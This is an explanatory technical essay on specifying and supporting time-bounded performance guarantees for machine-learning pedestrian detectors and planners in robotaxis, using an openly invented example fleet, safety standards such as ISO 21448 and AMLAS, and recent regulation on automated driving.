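# Guaranteeing the performance of machine-learning components in automated vehicles for a set period after deployment

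## What a performance guarantee for a set period has to say

An automated vehicle's machine-learning components are the parts of its software that engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand, such as a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images or a planner that picks the vehicle's path. A performance guarantee for a component is a claim, with stated confidence and assumptions, that a defined error rate will stay under a bound for a defined period and domain. The period, or guarantee window, begins when the component goes into service, and engineers measure it in calendar time or amount of driving. The claim is hard to support because all the evidence available on the first day of the window comes from before it.

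An imaginary fleet of 200 robotaxis (driverless taxis) operates in one city, and all figures about it, here and later, are invented. Each taxi drives 5,000 miles a month, so the fleet drives 1 million. The taxis average 0.1 relevant pedestrian encounters per mile, or 100,000 a month across the fleet. An encounter is relevant if the pedestrian is close enough to the vehicle's path for an error to matter. The component is the pedestrian detector, and the error of concern is late detection, which means finding the pedestrian too late for the vehicle to respond comfortably and safely.

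### Between the sensors and the brakes

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes the control of an autonomous system as a repeating loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. In a robotaxi, cameras and other sensors gather data, and the detector turns each image into a list of objects with positions and labels. A planner, learned or hand-written, uses that list to choose a path, and controllers turn the path into steering and braking. The detector's errors therefore affect how the car drives only through their effect on the planner's choices.

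To build the detector, engineers collect images, mark the pedestrians in them, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs closely match the marks. They then run the finished model on a separate set of images. The error rate on this set is an estimate of the generalisation error, which is the error on inputs not used in training. Engineers use a separate set because a model can score well on its training images by fitting their peculiarities.

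That estimate holds when situations occur as often as they did in the test set and have the same correct answers. Statisticians call this pattern of frequencies a distribution. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the population distribution, which is what actually occurs where the vehicle drives, from the sample distribution that developers see in their data. The sample only approximates the population and can differ from it systematically, for example if the recording vehicles mostly drove by day.

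Even a perfect sample represents only the months in which it was collected. Machine learning ordinarily assumes that the population distribution is fixed, but Abrecht and colleagues describe a case where it changed. Electric scooters appeared on the streets, but many detection datasets contained none, so a detector built on such data would generally label the rider a pedestrian. This kind of change is called a distribution shift. Because of such shifts, a test result applies to next month only as far as conditions that month resemble those in the test.

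The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions of place, road, weather, time and traffic for which engineers designed the system. It does not specify how often situations occur within those conditions, so a fleet that works the bar district at midnight and a fleet that does school runs can share an ODD but meet quite different distributions of situations. Exposure is the amount of operation in which an error could occur. For a pedestrian detector, the number of encounters with pedestrians measures exposure better than miles driven, since a mile of empty arterial road has no pedestrians to detect.

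### From a detector's error to harm

Many of a detector's errors harm no one. Engineers identify the ones that can cause harm by using the cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard that addresses dangerous behavior by road vehicles when nothing in them has broken. The standard also covers functions that use machine learning.

The chain begins with a triggering condition, which is a condition of a driving scenario that sets off the system's reaction. The condition activates a functional insufficiency, either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. When the insufficiency lies in a single element, such as a detector, it produces an output insufficiency. That faulty output, alone or combined with faulty outputs from other elements, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Harm follows only if the scenario also contains someone or something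 that could be harmed and nobody gains control of the event in time. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the system's perception.

For the robotaxi, the triggering condition might be a low sun behind a pedestrian. The detector handles backlit figures badly (functional insufficiency) and reports this one a second late (output insufficiency), so the vehicle brakes late (hazardous behaviour). If a radar had picked up the same pedestrian in time, the vehicle would have slowed anyway. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness that causes harm only in combination with another element's weakness. Abrecht and colleagues describe another kind of harmless error, where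 the network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for a different sign that also requires stopping. A benchmark counts that as a mistake, but the vehicle still stops. A guarantee should count hazard-relevant errors, those that can lead to harm at vehicle level.

The chain also explains how a component can get worse while its code stays the same. The insufficiency is frozen at release, but the triggering conditions come and go with the season and the street. The overall rate of late detections is a weighted sum:

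rate = Σ (share of encounters in situation *s*) × (chance of a late detection in situation *s*)

Suppose the detector is late in 1 of 500 backlit encounters and in 1 of 20,000 others. With 2% of encounters backlit, the overall rate is 0.89 per 10,000, or about 9 late detections a month. If shorter days raise the backlit share to 5%, the rate rises to 1.48 per 10,000, or about 15 a month.

### The parts of the promise

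Suppose the operator announces, "Our pedestrian detector is 99% accurate and will stay safe after launch." The table compares that sentence with a complete version, which uses example values for the bound, confidence level and window to illustrate the arithmetic. A real operator would have to derive the bound from the harm that it and its regulators can accept.

| Part | Vague promise | Complete version |
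| --- | --- | --- |
| Error counted | "accurate", with no error named | Late detections in relevant pedestrian encounters, as reviewers find them in the vehicle logs |
| Bound | 99% of an unstated total | At most 1 per 10,000 relevant encounters, on average over the window |
| Confidence | None | 95% |
| Domain | None | The fleet's service area, within the ODD, with the released software and sensors |
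| Window | "after launch" | Three months or 300,000 relevant encounters, whichever ends first |
| Assumptions | None | Backlit encounters stay below 2.5% of the total; sensors keep their calibration; log review finds every late detection |
| Response if it fails | None | The operator withdraws the vehicles from the affected conditions and reassesses the claim before they return |

If the 99% in the vague version referred to encounters, it would allow 1,000 errors a month in this fleet.

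In the classical reading, the confidence figure describes the method behind the claim. If the true rate were above the bound, a method with 95% confidence would wrongly approve the component at most 5% of the time. People often misread the figure as meaning that 5% of encounters go wrong. The same test data can support a loose bound with high confidence or a tight bound with low confidence, so the claim is incomplete unless it states both the bound and the confidence.

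*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) treats an assumption as a bridge between what someone has established about a model and what holds for the deployed system, and usefully requires that it be possible to find the assumption false. "The environment behaves reasonably" fails because no observation would count against it. "No distribution shift" passes because engineers can test for shift, but over a long window on city streets it will almost certainly turn out false. The 2.5% limit on backlit encounters in the table is more practical. The operator can check it every week, and it comes from the weighted sum above, which reaches 1 per 10,000 when the backlit share is just over 2.5%.

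Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 research papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance. They found that researchers often underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely state their assumptions about neural networks. These are academic papers, so the finding does not directly apply to what companies write in their internal documents.

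The response, in the last row of the table, connects the guarantee to the safety case. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. He then asks who or what handles a departure from that environment. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, so the operator has to specify the response in advance. The guarantee is one claim within the safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) notes that confidence in such an argument changes after deployment and that engineers need a way to reflect this.

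### Three readings of one bound

"At most 1 late detection per 10,000 encounters for three months" is still ambiguous. It can mean that the rate stays within the bound at every moment of the three months, or that the average rate over the period does. It can also mean a cap on the total number of late detections, here 30, since the fleet is expected to have 300,000 encounters in that time. The table shows how many late detections each of three invented detectors would produce on average.

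| Detector and fleet | Rate per 10,000 in months 1, 2 and 3 | Encounters | Late detections | Every moment | Average | Cap of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worsening detector, 200 vehicles | 0.4, 0.6, 1.8 | 300,000 | 28 | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Steady detector, fleet grows to 300 and then 400 vehicles | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 450,000 | 36 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Poor detector, 120 vehicles | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 180,000 | 27 | Fails | Fails | Holds |

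The worsening detector is the troubling one because it ends the window at nearly twice the permitted rate but still meets the cap, since two good early months offset the bad one. The poor detector meets the cap only because 80 vehicles were not driven.

A cap also needs a margin for chance variation. If late detections are independent, a detector that averages 28 per window will produce more than 30 in roughly three windows out of ten, even if its quality doesn't change.

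The every-moment reading comes closest to what a pedestrian would want, but it is the hardest to check. The fleet has about 3,300 relevant encounters a day, so even a detector exactly at the bound is late only about once in three days, and a day without a late detection is hardly evidence that the detector met the bound that day. The operator can instead state a bound for each situation rather than for each moment.

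Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, do this for a current object detector on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. They call the per-situation claims conditional guarantees and the aggregate a marginal guarantee. Over all conditions, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 labelled people, or 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22. Those 22 people are fewer than one in a thousand of the total, so the detector could have missed them all without noticeably changing the average. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample is small and some of these people may appear in the same picture. The test also counted all labelled people alike, whether or not a vehicle was heading towards them, so the 35% overall miss rate is not a rate of hazard-relevant errors.

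Civil aviation uses all three readings together. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) mainly uses an average: the predicted number of occurrences over the whole operating life of every airplane of a type, divided by their total flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. The guidance also expresses this limit in words, as a failure that is not expected to occur in the life of the entire fleet, which amounts to a cap of zero.

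A limit on average risk is not enough when a catastrophe needs two failures and one of them can stay hidden for many flights. In a simple FAA example, the hidden failure is present with probability 1 in 1,000, so the second failure can have a probability of at most 1 in a million per hour to meet the average limit of 1 in a billion. But an airplane with the hidden failure flies at a thousand times the average risk, so the FAA limits the risk in that state separately. A robotaxi operator who promises an average can likewise add a limit for the worst situation in the ODD.

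### Neither a warranty nor a proof

In everyday speech, a guarantee is often a warranty. Under the U.S. Code's *Consumer Product Warranties* chapter, a written warranty can be a promise that a product will meet "a specified level of performance over a specified period of time", or an undertaking to repair, replace or refund it if it falls short. The chapter lets regulators require the seller to disclose the parts covered, the period, the exclusions and the remedy. A performance guarantee specifies most of the same things, but it also includes a level of confidence, which is not on that list. A seller can warrant a product it expects to fail often, if it budgets for refunds, and keep its promise by paying them. A statistical guarantee is a claim about the error rate itself, so paying refunds cannot make it true.

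A formal proof covers every case within a mathematical model, so one counterexample refutes it, whereas a bound of 1 in 10,000 can still be correct if a late detection occurs. To explain how a proof applies on the road, Li and colleagues distinguish an abstract guarantee, which holds for a model and its data, from an operational guarantee, which holds for a real system in its real environment. The operational guarantee follows from the abstract one only if the assumptions that link them are true.

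For the robotaxi, engineers might prove that the planner always stops short of a pedestrian if the detector reports them at least three seconds before the vehicle would reach them. The proof would assume stated limits on speed and road grip. Even if the proof is correct, safety still depends on how often the detector reports pedestrians that early, which only a statistical claim about the detector can cover.

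## Deciding what counts as adequate performance

A pedestrian detector performs adequately if the vehicle relying on it is safe enough, so someone has to decide how safe the vehicle must be before engineers can set a bound for the detector. Regulators and developers use three standards for the vehicle: the absence of unreasonable risk, a positive risk balance compared with human drivers, and the performance expected of a competent and careful human driver. None of these includes a number for the detector, so engineers have to work one out. The result depends heavily on how often a late detection leads to an injury, which is hard to estimate.

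### How safe the vehicle must be

In vehicle engineering, "safe" usually means free of unreasonable risk. *Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) traces this definition through UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, and judges it clear enough for developers to use. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. The definition is broad, so a vehicle that rolls through stop signs can pose an unreasonable risk even if it has had few crashes.

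It doesn't settle how much risk is reasonable. Both regulations use human driving as the baseline, and the review finds it unclear how a developer should treat anything beyond net accident statistics. In the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of 80 responses to a British call for evidence, some respondents called the phrase too vague to apply. They also saw a possible conflict with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which uses terms such as "acceptably safe".

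A positive risk balance requires automated vehicles to cause less harm than human drivers, which replaces the judgement about reasonableness with a comparison. A German ethics commission adopted this rule in 2017, as Koopman and Widen (2024) recount in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, and the German car industry has followed it since. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW applied it to its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The rule is attractive because engineers can calculate the risk balance. In the method described in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), they multiply the chance of a crash in each scenario in the ODD by the crash's consequences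 and by how often the scenario occurs, then add up the results.

Koopman and Widen accept the comparison with human drivers as necessary but argue that it is not enough. The result depends on which human drivers are chosen. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest, so a fleet that keeps to safer roads can beat the state average without driving well. Comparing a new fleet with older human-driven vehicles can also be misleading. If automatic emergency braking accounts for the whole improvement, the computer driver may be making the vehicle less safe.

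Researchers also disagree about how much safer than human drivers automated vehicles must be. Koopman and Widen cite 2018 research by Liu and colleagues, which found that vehicles four to five times as safe as a human driver were tolerable, but that broad acceptance required a hundredfold improvement. Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 for deploying automated vehicles when they are 10% better than human drivers.

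Deaths are too rare to show early on whether automated vehicles are safer than human drivers. American drivers average about one death per 74 million miles, and Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025. Injuries are more frequent, and over those miles Waymo reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

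Koopman and Widen's last objection concerns who gets hurt. Better data can't fix this problem, though it can fix a poor baseline. They imagine a fleet that halves total deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. The total doesn't show who died, however carefully engineers calculate it, so an operator who uses a risk balance needs separate limits for groups of road users.

The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving combine freedom from unreasonable risk with a human standard. According to a United Nations (2026) notice, Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. The regulation requires automated driving to be at least as safe as that of a competent and careful human driver. The rules don't define this driver and, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*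 (2026), they prescribe no single performance metric. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept. They could model a reference driver or assess behaviours, and no approach would count as better than another.

Britain's government defends the standard of a careful and competent driver in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on safety principles. It argues that such a driver is better than the average one, since the average includes drunk or distracted drivers, and that a stricter British rule would delay vehicles that meet the international one. Some respondents to the call for evidence found the standard unambitious for machines that don't tire. Others doubted that anyone could define it, because British case law sets no absolute standard for careless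 driving and so none for careful driving. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The British paper rejects a numerical target because early fleets would produce too little data to test one, collision records are unreliable in some areas, and crashes can be counted only after the decision to authorise. It relies instead on behaviours such as detecting and responding to hazards proactively, and expects vehicles that behave carefully to be as safe collectively as careful drivers. That inference is weak for rare errors. For example, a detector that is late in 1 of 200 encounters has a 37% chance of completing 200 staged crossings without a late detection.

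### From the vehicle to the detector

The robotaxi operator first has to decide when a detection is late. A vehicle needs room to react and to brake:

distance needed = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

With a delay of half a second and comfortable braking at 3 metres per second squared, a vehicle needs about 18 metres to stop at 20 mph, 37 metres at 30 mph and 62 metres at 40 mph. A detection is late if the pedestrian is already closer than that. Some pedestrians only become visible within that distance, such as those who step out from behind a van. For them, the operator can use a standard based on human response times. One suggestion in the British responses was that automated vehicles should beat the 1.6 seconds that courts accept as a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive a hazard and respond. At 30 mph, a car covers about 21 metres in that time.

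The rate of late detections that the vehicle can tolerate then follows in four steps.

1. The operator sets a limit for the whole vehicle. Suppose it settles on one injury collision per million miles from all causes within its control.
2. It gives the detector a share of that limit. A tenth leaves one injury collision caused by the detector per 10 million miles, or 1e-7 per mile.
3. It converts miles to encounters. At 0.1 relevant encounters per mile, 10 million miles contain 1 million encounters, so the limit is one injury collision per million encounters.
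4. It allows for the late detections that end harmlessly. If 1 in 1,000 ends in an injury collision, the detector can be late 1,000 times per million encounters.

In one line:

bound = 1e-7 / (0.1 × 1/1,000) = 1 late detection per 1,000 encounters

The fleet has 100,000 encounters a month, so the bound permits 100 late detections a month and, on average, one injury collision every ten months.

The choice of standard matters only in the first step, when the limit is set. Under a risk balance, the limit comes from crash statistics for a chosen group of drivers. The competent and careful driver standard can also yield a limit if someone estimates how often such drivers injure people. The two calculations then differ mainly in which drivers they exclude from the statistics. Freedom from unreasonable risk provides no figure until the operator and its regulator agree on one.

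The detector's one-tenth share in the second step is a design decision, and a larger share would leave less for everything else. False alarms also need a share, because a vehicle that brakes when no one is there can cause a rear-end collision. Making a detector more sensitive to pedestrians usually produces more false alarms.

The fourth step covers everything that can rescue the vehicle after a late detection, including its other sensors. Werling and colleagues show how much these sensors can help with the example of a vehicle that brakes when at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, which gives estimated miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002 after an allowance for the small sample. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian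 is 1.1 in 100,000, roughly a hundredth of the best single sensor's miss probability.

That gain depends on the sensors failing independently. If some condition defeats both sensors in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, the vehicle's miss rate must be at least that high, and that is already nine times the calculated figure. Engineers who loosen a detector's bound because a radar backs it up therefore need evidence about the situations in which both fail.

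### If the injury estimate is wrong

The 1 in 1,000 is the least certain number in the derivation. The table shows the effect if it is ten times too high or too low.

| Late detections that end in an injury collision | Correct bound | Late detections permitted per month | Injury collisions per 10 million miles if the operator keeps the bound of 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 100 encounters | 1,000 | 0.1 |
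| 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 encounters | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 per 10,000 encounters | 10 | 10 |

If the true figure is 1 in 100, a detector exactly at the original bound causes an injury every month, which alone uses up the limit for the whole vehicle. The detector in the earlier example, which performs poorly in low sun, averaged about 9 late detections a month, rising to about 15 as the days shortened. It passes comfortably if the estimate is right, but if the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, it barely passes in the brighter months and fails in the darker ones.

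The operator can estimate the share of late detections that cause an injury by taking recorded encounters, delaying the detection in simulation, and counting how many end in a collision at a speed that would injure someone. Waiting for real injuries would take too long. With 9 late detections a month, of which 1 in 1,000 causes an injury, the first injury would take about nine years on average. Werling and colleagues use simulation in this way at BMW, with a model of injury risk, and then vary the inputs to find which ones affect the result most.

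The figure also depends on the vehicle's speed, planner and brakes, and on how quickly pedestrians get out of the way, so an operator that moves its taxis to faster roads has to repeat the calculation even if the detector stays the same. The operator in the example adopts 1 per 1,000 and lists the injury estimate among the assumptions it must keep checking. A more cautious operator would promise 1 per 10,000.

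The definition of an encounter needs the same care. If the operator starts counting pedestrians on the far pavement, the number of encounters rises while the number of dangerous errors stays the same, so the measured error rate falls even though the detector hasn't improved. Any change to the definition has to go back through the third and fourth steps.

### Why average benchmark scores are not enough

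Developers commonly compare detectors by mean average precision. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a hand-drawn box for the same kind of object closely enough. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that it finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence scores raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class of object, such as cars, signs or pedestrians, and mean average precision is the mean of those areas over all the classes.

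A vehicle runs its detector at one confidence setting, so the detector's average performance over all settings doesn't show how well it performs at the one in use. The mean over classes can also rise when the detector gets better at detecting cars but worse at detecting pedestrians.

The score doesn't distinguish pedestrians near the vehicle's path from those far away. Suppose a test set has 9,000 labelled pedestrians who are distant or well off the path, and 1,000 who are close to it.

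| Invented detector | Distant pedestrians found | Close pedestrians found | Overall recall | Close pedestrians missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8,100 | 990 | 90.9% | 10 |
| B | 8,640 | 950 | 95.9% | 50 |

Detector B has the better average and misses five times as many of the people it could hit.

Benchmarks of this kind also score each image separately, while a vehicle approaching a pedestrian receives a run of images. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames, the camera delivers ten frames a second, and a detection counts as late if the pedestrian is missed for a full second. If each miss is independent of the last, ten in a row happen once in 10 billion runs. If the misses all come from the one pedestrian in ten whom the detector never recognises, the late rate is 1 in 10. Misses do cluster, because consecutive frames look alike, but the per-frame score doesn't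 show how much. A detector with this score could therefore meet the bound of 1 in 1,000 easily or exceed it a hundredfold.

Errors also differ in how badly they end. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the standard formulas for training a network give every example equal weight, whereas safety engineers multiply how often something happens by how severe it is. They propose adding weights for severity, or showing the network more of the severe cases. (The second method suits training. Engineers can't read a real-world error rate from a test set with extra dangerous scenes unless they correct for the extra scenes.)

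A score that weights late detections by their risk of injury can reveal a change that a plain count misses. Suppose 80 of the fleet's 100 permitted late detections a month happen on slow streets, where 1 in 2,000 ends in an injury, and 20 happen on faster roads, where 6 in 2,000 do. The expected number of injury collisions is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.1 a month. A retrained detector then makes 40 late detections on slow streets and 60 on faster roads. The count is still 100, but the expected number of injury collisions doubles to 0.2 a month.

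Weights must be based on a measurable proxy for danger. Two simple candidates are distance headway (the gap to the road user ahead) and time to collision. In work for UN regulators, the European Commission reported in October 2026 on a test of how well each measure separates crashes from normal driving; the online catalogue GlobalAutoRegs summarises the document. The test used SHRP2, a collection of driving records that contains 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, distance headway scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. For a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, distance headway therefore ranks the pair wrongly about one time in nine, and time to collision about one time in six. These results support using either as a rough weight. But the test measured driving, not perception, so it doesn't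 show whether a detector score weighted by distance predicts injuries to pedestrians.

Severity weights still won't show whether a detector is worse at seeing some people than others. Respondents to the British call for evidence worried about children, who are low in the sensors' view, and about wheelchair users and people with darker skin. Suppose that 2,000 of the fleet's 100,000 monthly encounters involve children, and that the detector is late in 20 of these and in 80 of the other 98,000. With 100 late detections in total, it meets a bound of 1 in 1,000, even though its rate for children is ten times that limit. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission ethics report which recommends that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm than before, even if total harm falls. To follow this recommendation, the operator has to set a bound for each group and label its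 test encounters by group.

### Writing the requirement down

The people who train the detector can make little use of a bound until someone turns it into a property they can test. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for this called AMLAS. Each of its six stages produces part of the component's safety case. The first two stages deal with requirements, and the other four with data, training, verification and deployment.

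In the first stage, engineers describe what the component must do in the vehicle without mentioning machine learning. The worked example is a stop-sign detector. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, then use the number of signs the vehicle will meet to calculate the acceptable chance of missing each one. The camera's frame rate and the logic of the decision software determine how many frames the detector must find the sign in, while speed and worst-case braking determine the distance at which it must do so. The resulting requirements are that the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

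These numbers illustrate the method, and some would need more work before use. The first number could mean 95% of the frames for each sign or 95% of all frames pooled together. If frames are pooled, a detector could pass while missing one sign in twenty in every frame. The second number would allow 18 false frames a minute from a camera at 30 frames a second, which is tolerable only if later software ignores brief detections.

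The second stage translates the requirements into terms the machine-learning team can use. AMLAS requires at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness, meaning performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. In the example, mean average precision must be at least 0.90 and must not fall below that across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Paterson and colleagues say engineers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three of the earlier requirements. That would be difficult because averaging hides so much detail, and a team building the pedestrian detector would do better to test late detections per encounter directly.

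AMLAS offers two ways to check the translation: experts can review it, or engineers can simulate a vehicle whose component meets the requirements and observe what happens. The second is a strong test if the simulated detector only just meets them. If that vehicle injures more people than the limit allows, the requirement is too loose, whatever the real detector achieves. The engineers then draw up the argument as a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and lists its assumptions. For the robotaxi, the content might look like this:

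| Entry | Pedestrian detector |
| --- | --- |
| Limit from the vehicle | One injury collision caused by the detector per 10 million miles |
| Requirement on the component | At most 1 late detection per 1,000 relevant encounters, with separate limits for children and wheelchair users |
| Test for the learned model | Late detections counted over whole encounters, at the confidence setting used on the road |
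| Robustness | The same limit in rain, at night and against low sun |
| Assumptions | 0.1 encounters per mile; 1 in 1,000 late detections injures; half a second of delay; braking at 3 metres per second squared |
| Check on the translation | Simulation with a detector that only just meets the limit |

Recording the assumptions lets someone who later changes the planner or the service area find out which requirements to recalculate.

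AMLAS assumes that the vehicle's safety process has already given the component the right requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification on AI in road vehicles, makes a similar assumption. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, it addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour that results from faulty outputs, systematic errors and hardware failures in AI elements. It describes safety-related properties that developers can use to argue that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. But Werling and colleagues object that it assumes someone has already used ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults, and ISO 21448 to break a vehicle-level limit down into error rates and assign them to the AI component. They argue that neither standard provides this breakdown for systems at Level 3 and above, although ISO 21448 suggests it without being clear about the method.

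They have a reason to emphasise the gap because they are promoting a framework that fills it, but the assumption in AMLAS also supports their claim. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), the technical specification ISO/TS 5083, does cover the vehicle's side of the problem. It has clauses on choosing a risk criterion and deriving safety requirements, and its example solutions include a quantitative risk balance. An operator that follows these documents still has to choose its own shares and estimate its own injury probabilities.

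### Learned planners and end-to-end systems

A planner's output changes its next input, because the vehicle moves and the people around it react. This closed loop makes adequate performance harder to define for a planner than for a detector, which has a right answer for each image. At a crossing, for example, a planner might reasonably slow early, stop, or wait for a cyclist to pass first.

The easy way to score a planner is to compare its choices, moment by moment, with recordings of human drivers. These scores can be misleadingly low or high. A planner that drives safely but waits two seconds longer than the human did gets a poor score. If a planner's path drifts 2 centimetres to the left at every step, it still gets an excellent score, because the test returns it to the human's path each time. On the road, the drift would go uncorrected, and at ten steps a second it would move the vehicle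 a metre in five seconds.

Small errors can also compound. Suppose a planner makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step of a 100-step manoeuvre. If it recovers immediately, the expected number of bad steps is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If the first mistake takes it into situations that its training data didn't cover and it never recovers, every later step is bad too, and the expected number is about 5. The error rate on recorded data is the same in both cases, so engineers can measure the planner's ability to recover only by letting it drive, in simulation or on a road.

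A planner is therefore judged over whole encounters. The operator can count the encounters in which the vehicle passes too close to a pedestrian or collides, and derive a bound from the vehicle's limit as it did for the detector. The simulated pedestrians have to react realistically, because any planner will look good if they always get out of the way. AMLAS is less helpful here because it focuses mainly on components that learn from labelled examples before release, and planners that learn by trial and error fall outside that focus.

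The detector's bound also depends on this loop, because late detections cause less harm when the planner slows the vehicle near crowded pavements. If the operator replaces the planner, the existing evidence no longer supports the estimate of 1 injury per 1,000 late detections or the bound based on it.

In an end-to-end system, a single AI model does the whole driving task from perception to decision, so there may be no separate detector whose errors can be bounded. Developers can train such a model to list pedestrians as well, but its steering and braking need not depend on that list. The operator can instead count late responses, meaning encounters in which the vehicle begins to slow or steer too late. If the model is allotted the detector's share of the vehicle's injury-collision limit and an equal share for the planner, its limit is two injury collisions per 10 million miles. A late response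 is more dangerous than a late detection, which the rest of the vehicle can sometimes make up for. If 1 in 100 late responses injures someone, the bound is 2 late responses per 10,000 encounters.

Behavioural standards such as the British principles suit these systems because an examiner can judge how a vehicle behaves around pedestrians without knowing what is inside it. But without separate parts, the operator can't multiply the small failure rates of independent sensors, as in the BMW example, unless it adds a separate safeguard around the model. After a late response, the operator may also be unable to tell whether the model failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them but planned the wrong response.

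Japan raised these problems with UN regulators in a proposal dated 3 October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Japan credits end-to-end systems with responding flexibly to traffic and costing less to deploy, since they depend less on high-definition maps. Its concerns are that it is hard to see how the model reaches decisions, to reproduce its behaviour, and to find the root causes of an accident. Japan proposes that the regulators identify the key issues, then discuss them along with possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and finally consider amending the rules. The proposal contains no threshold or test. Reproducibility matters most for a guarantee, because engineers who can't reproduce a failure have trouble showing that a change to the model has removed it.

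## Finding out what will change after release, and how fast

The robotaxi operator wants to promise that its detector's rate of late detections will stay at or below 1 per 1,000 relevant encounters for three months. During that time, changes in the streets, the people on them, the sensors, or the software around the detector can affect its error rate. The operator can list many of these changes in advance, but estimating how fast they raise the error rate is harder and requires timestamped records covering a long period.

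### Four kinds of distribution shift

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) sorts distribution shifts by whether P(x), P(y) or P(y | x) changes. Here, x is an image that reaches the detector and y is the correct output. P(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, P(y) how often each correct output occurs, and P(y | x) how likely y is to be the correct output for a given x.

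In a covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) doesn't. Their example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The correct label for a person is the same in the dark, but the detector receives more of the images it handles badly. An operator that has measured the chance of a late detection in each situation can use the weighted sum to recalculate the overall rate for any forecast of how often each situation will occur. The hypothetical detector that handles low sun badly would exceed 1 per 1,000 only if nearly half of all encounters were backlit. The recalculation depends on the categories being fine enough. If low sun is much worse over a wet road than over a dry one, "backlit" is too coarse a category.

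In a label shift, the proportion of each kind of object, P(y), changes, but each kind looks the same as before. The invented detector that meets the bound exactly is late in 1 of 100 encounters with children. When the school term starts, encounters with children rise from 2,000 to 6,000 a month, while the total stays at 100,000. The detector is now late about 137 times a month, although it is no worse at detecting children or anyone else.

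A label shift also makes the detector's confidence scores out of date. Suppose one in ten dim, low shapes of a certain kind used to be a child and the rest were bins. If children become three times as common and bins don't, there are three children for every nine bins, so one such shape in four is a child. The detector still gives each shape about a 10% chance of being a child, because it was trained on the old frequencies. If the operator chose a setting that ignores such shapes, the vehicle now ignores more children.

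Concept shift means that P(y | x) changes, so the same image has a different correct answer. What counts as a pedestrian rarely changes, but how the vehicle should respond to one can easily change. Suppose a city that gave priority only to pedestrians already crossing extends it to those waiting at the kerb. Driving past a waiting pedestrian, which used to be correct, is now an error. Rerunning the old test set won't reveal the planner's error, because the labels follow the old rule. The operator has to notice the new law and relabel the data.

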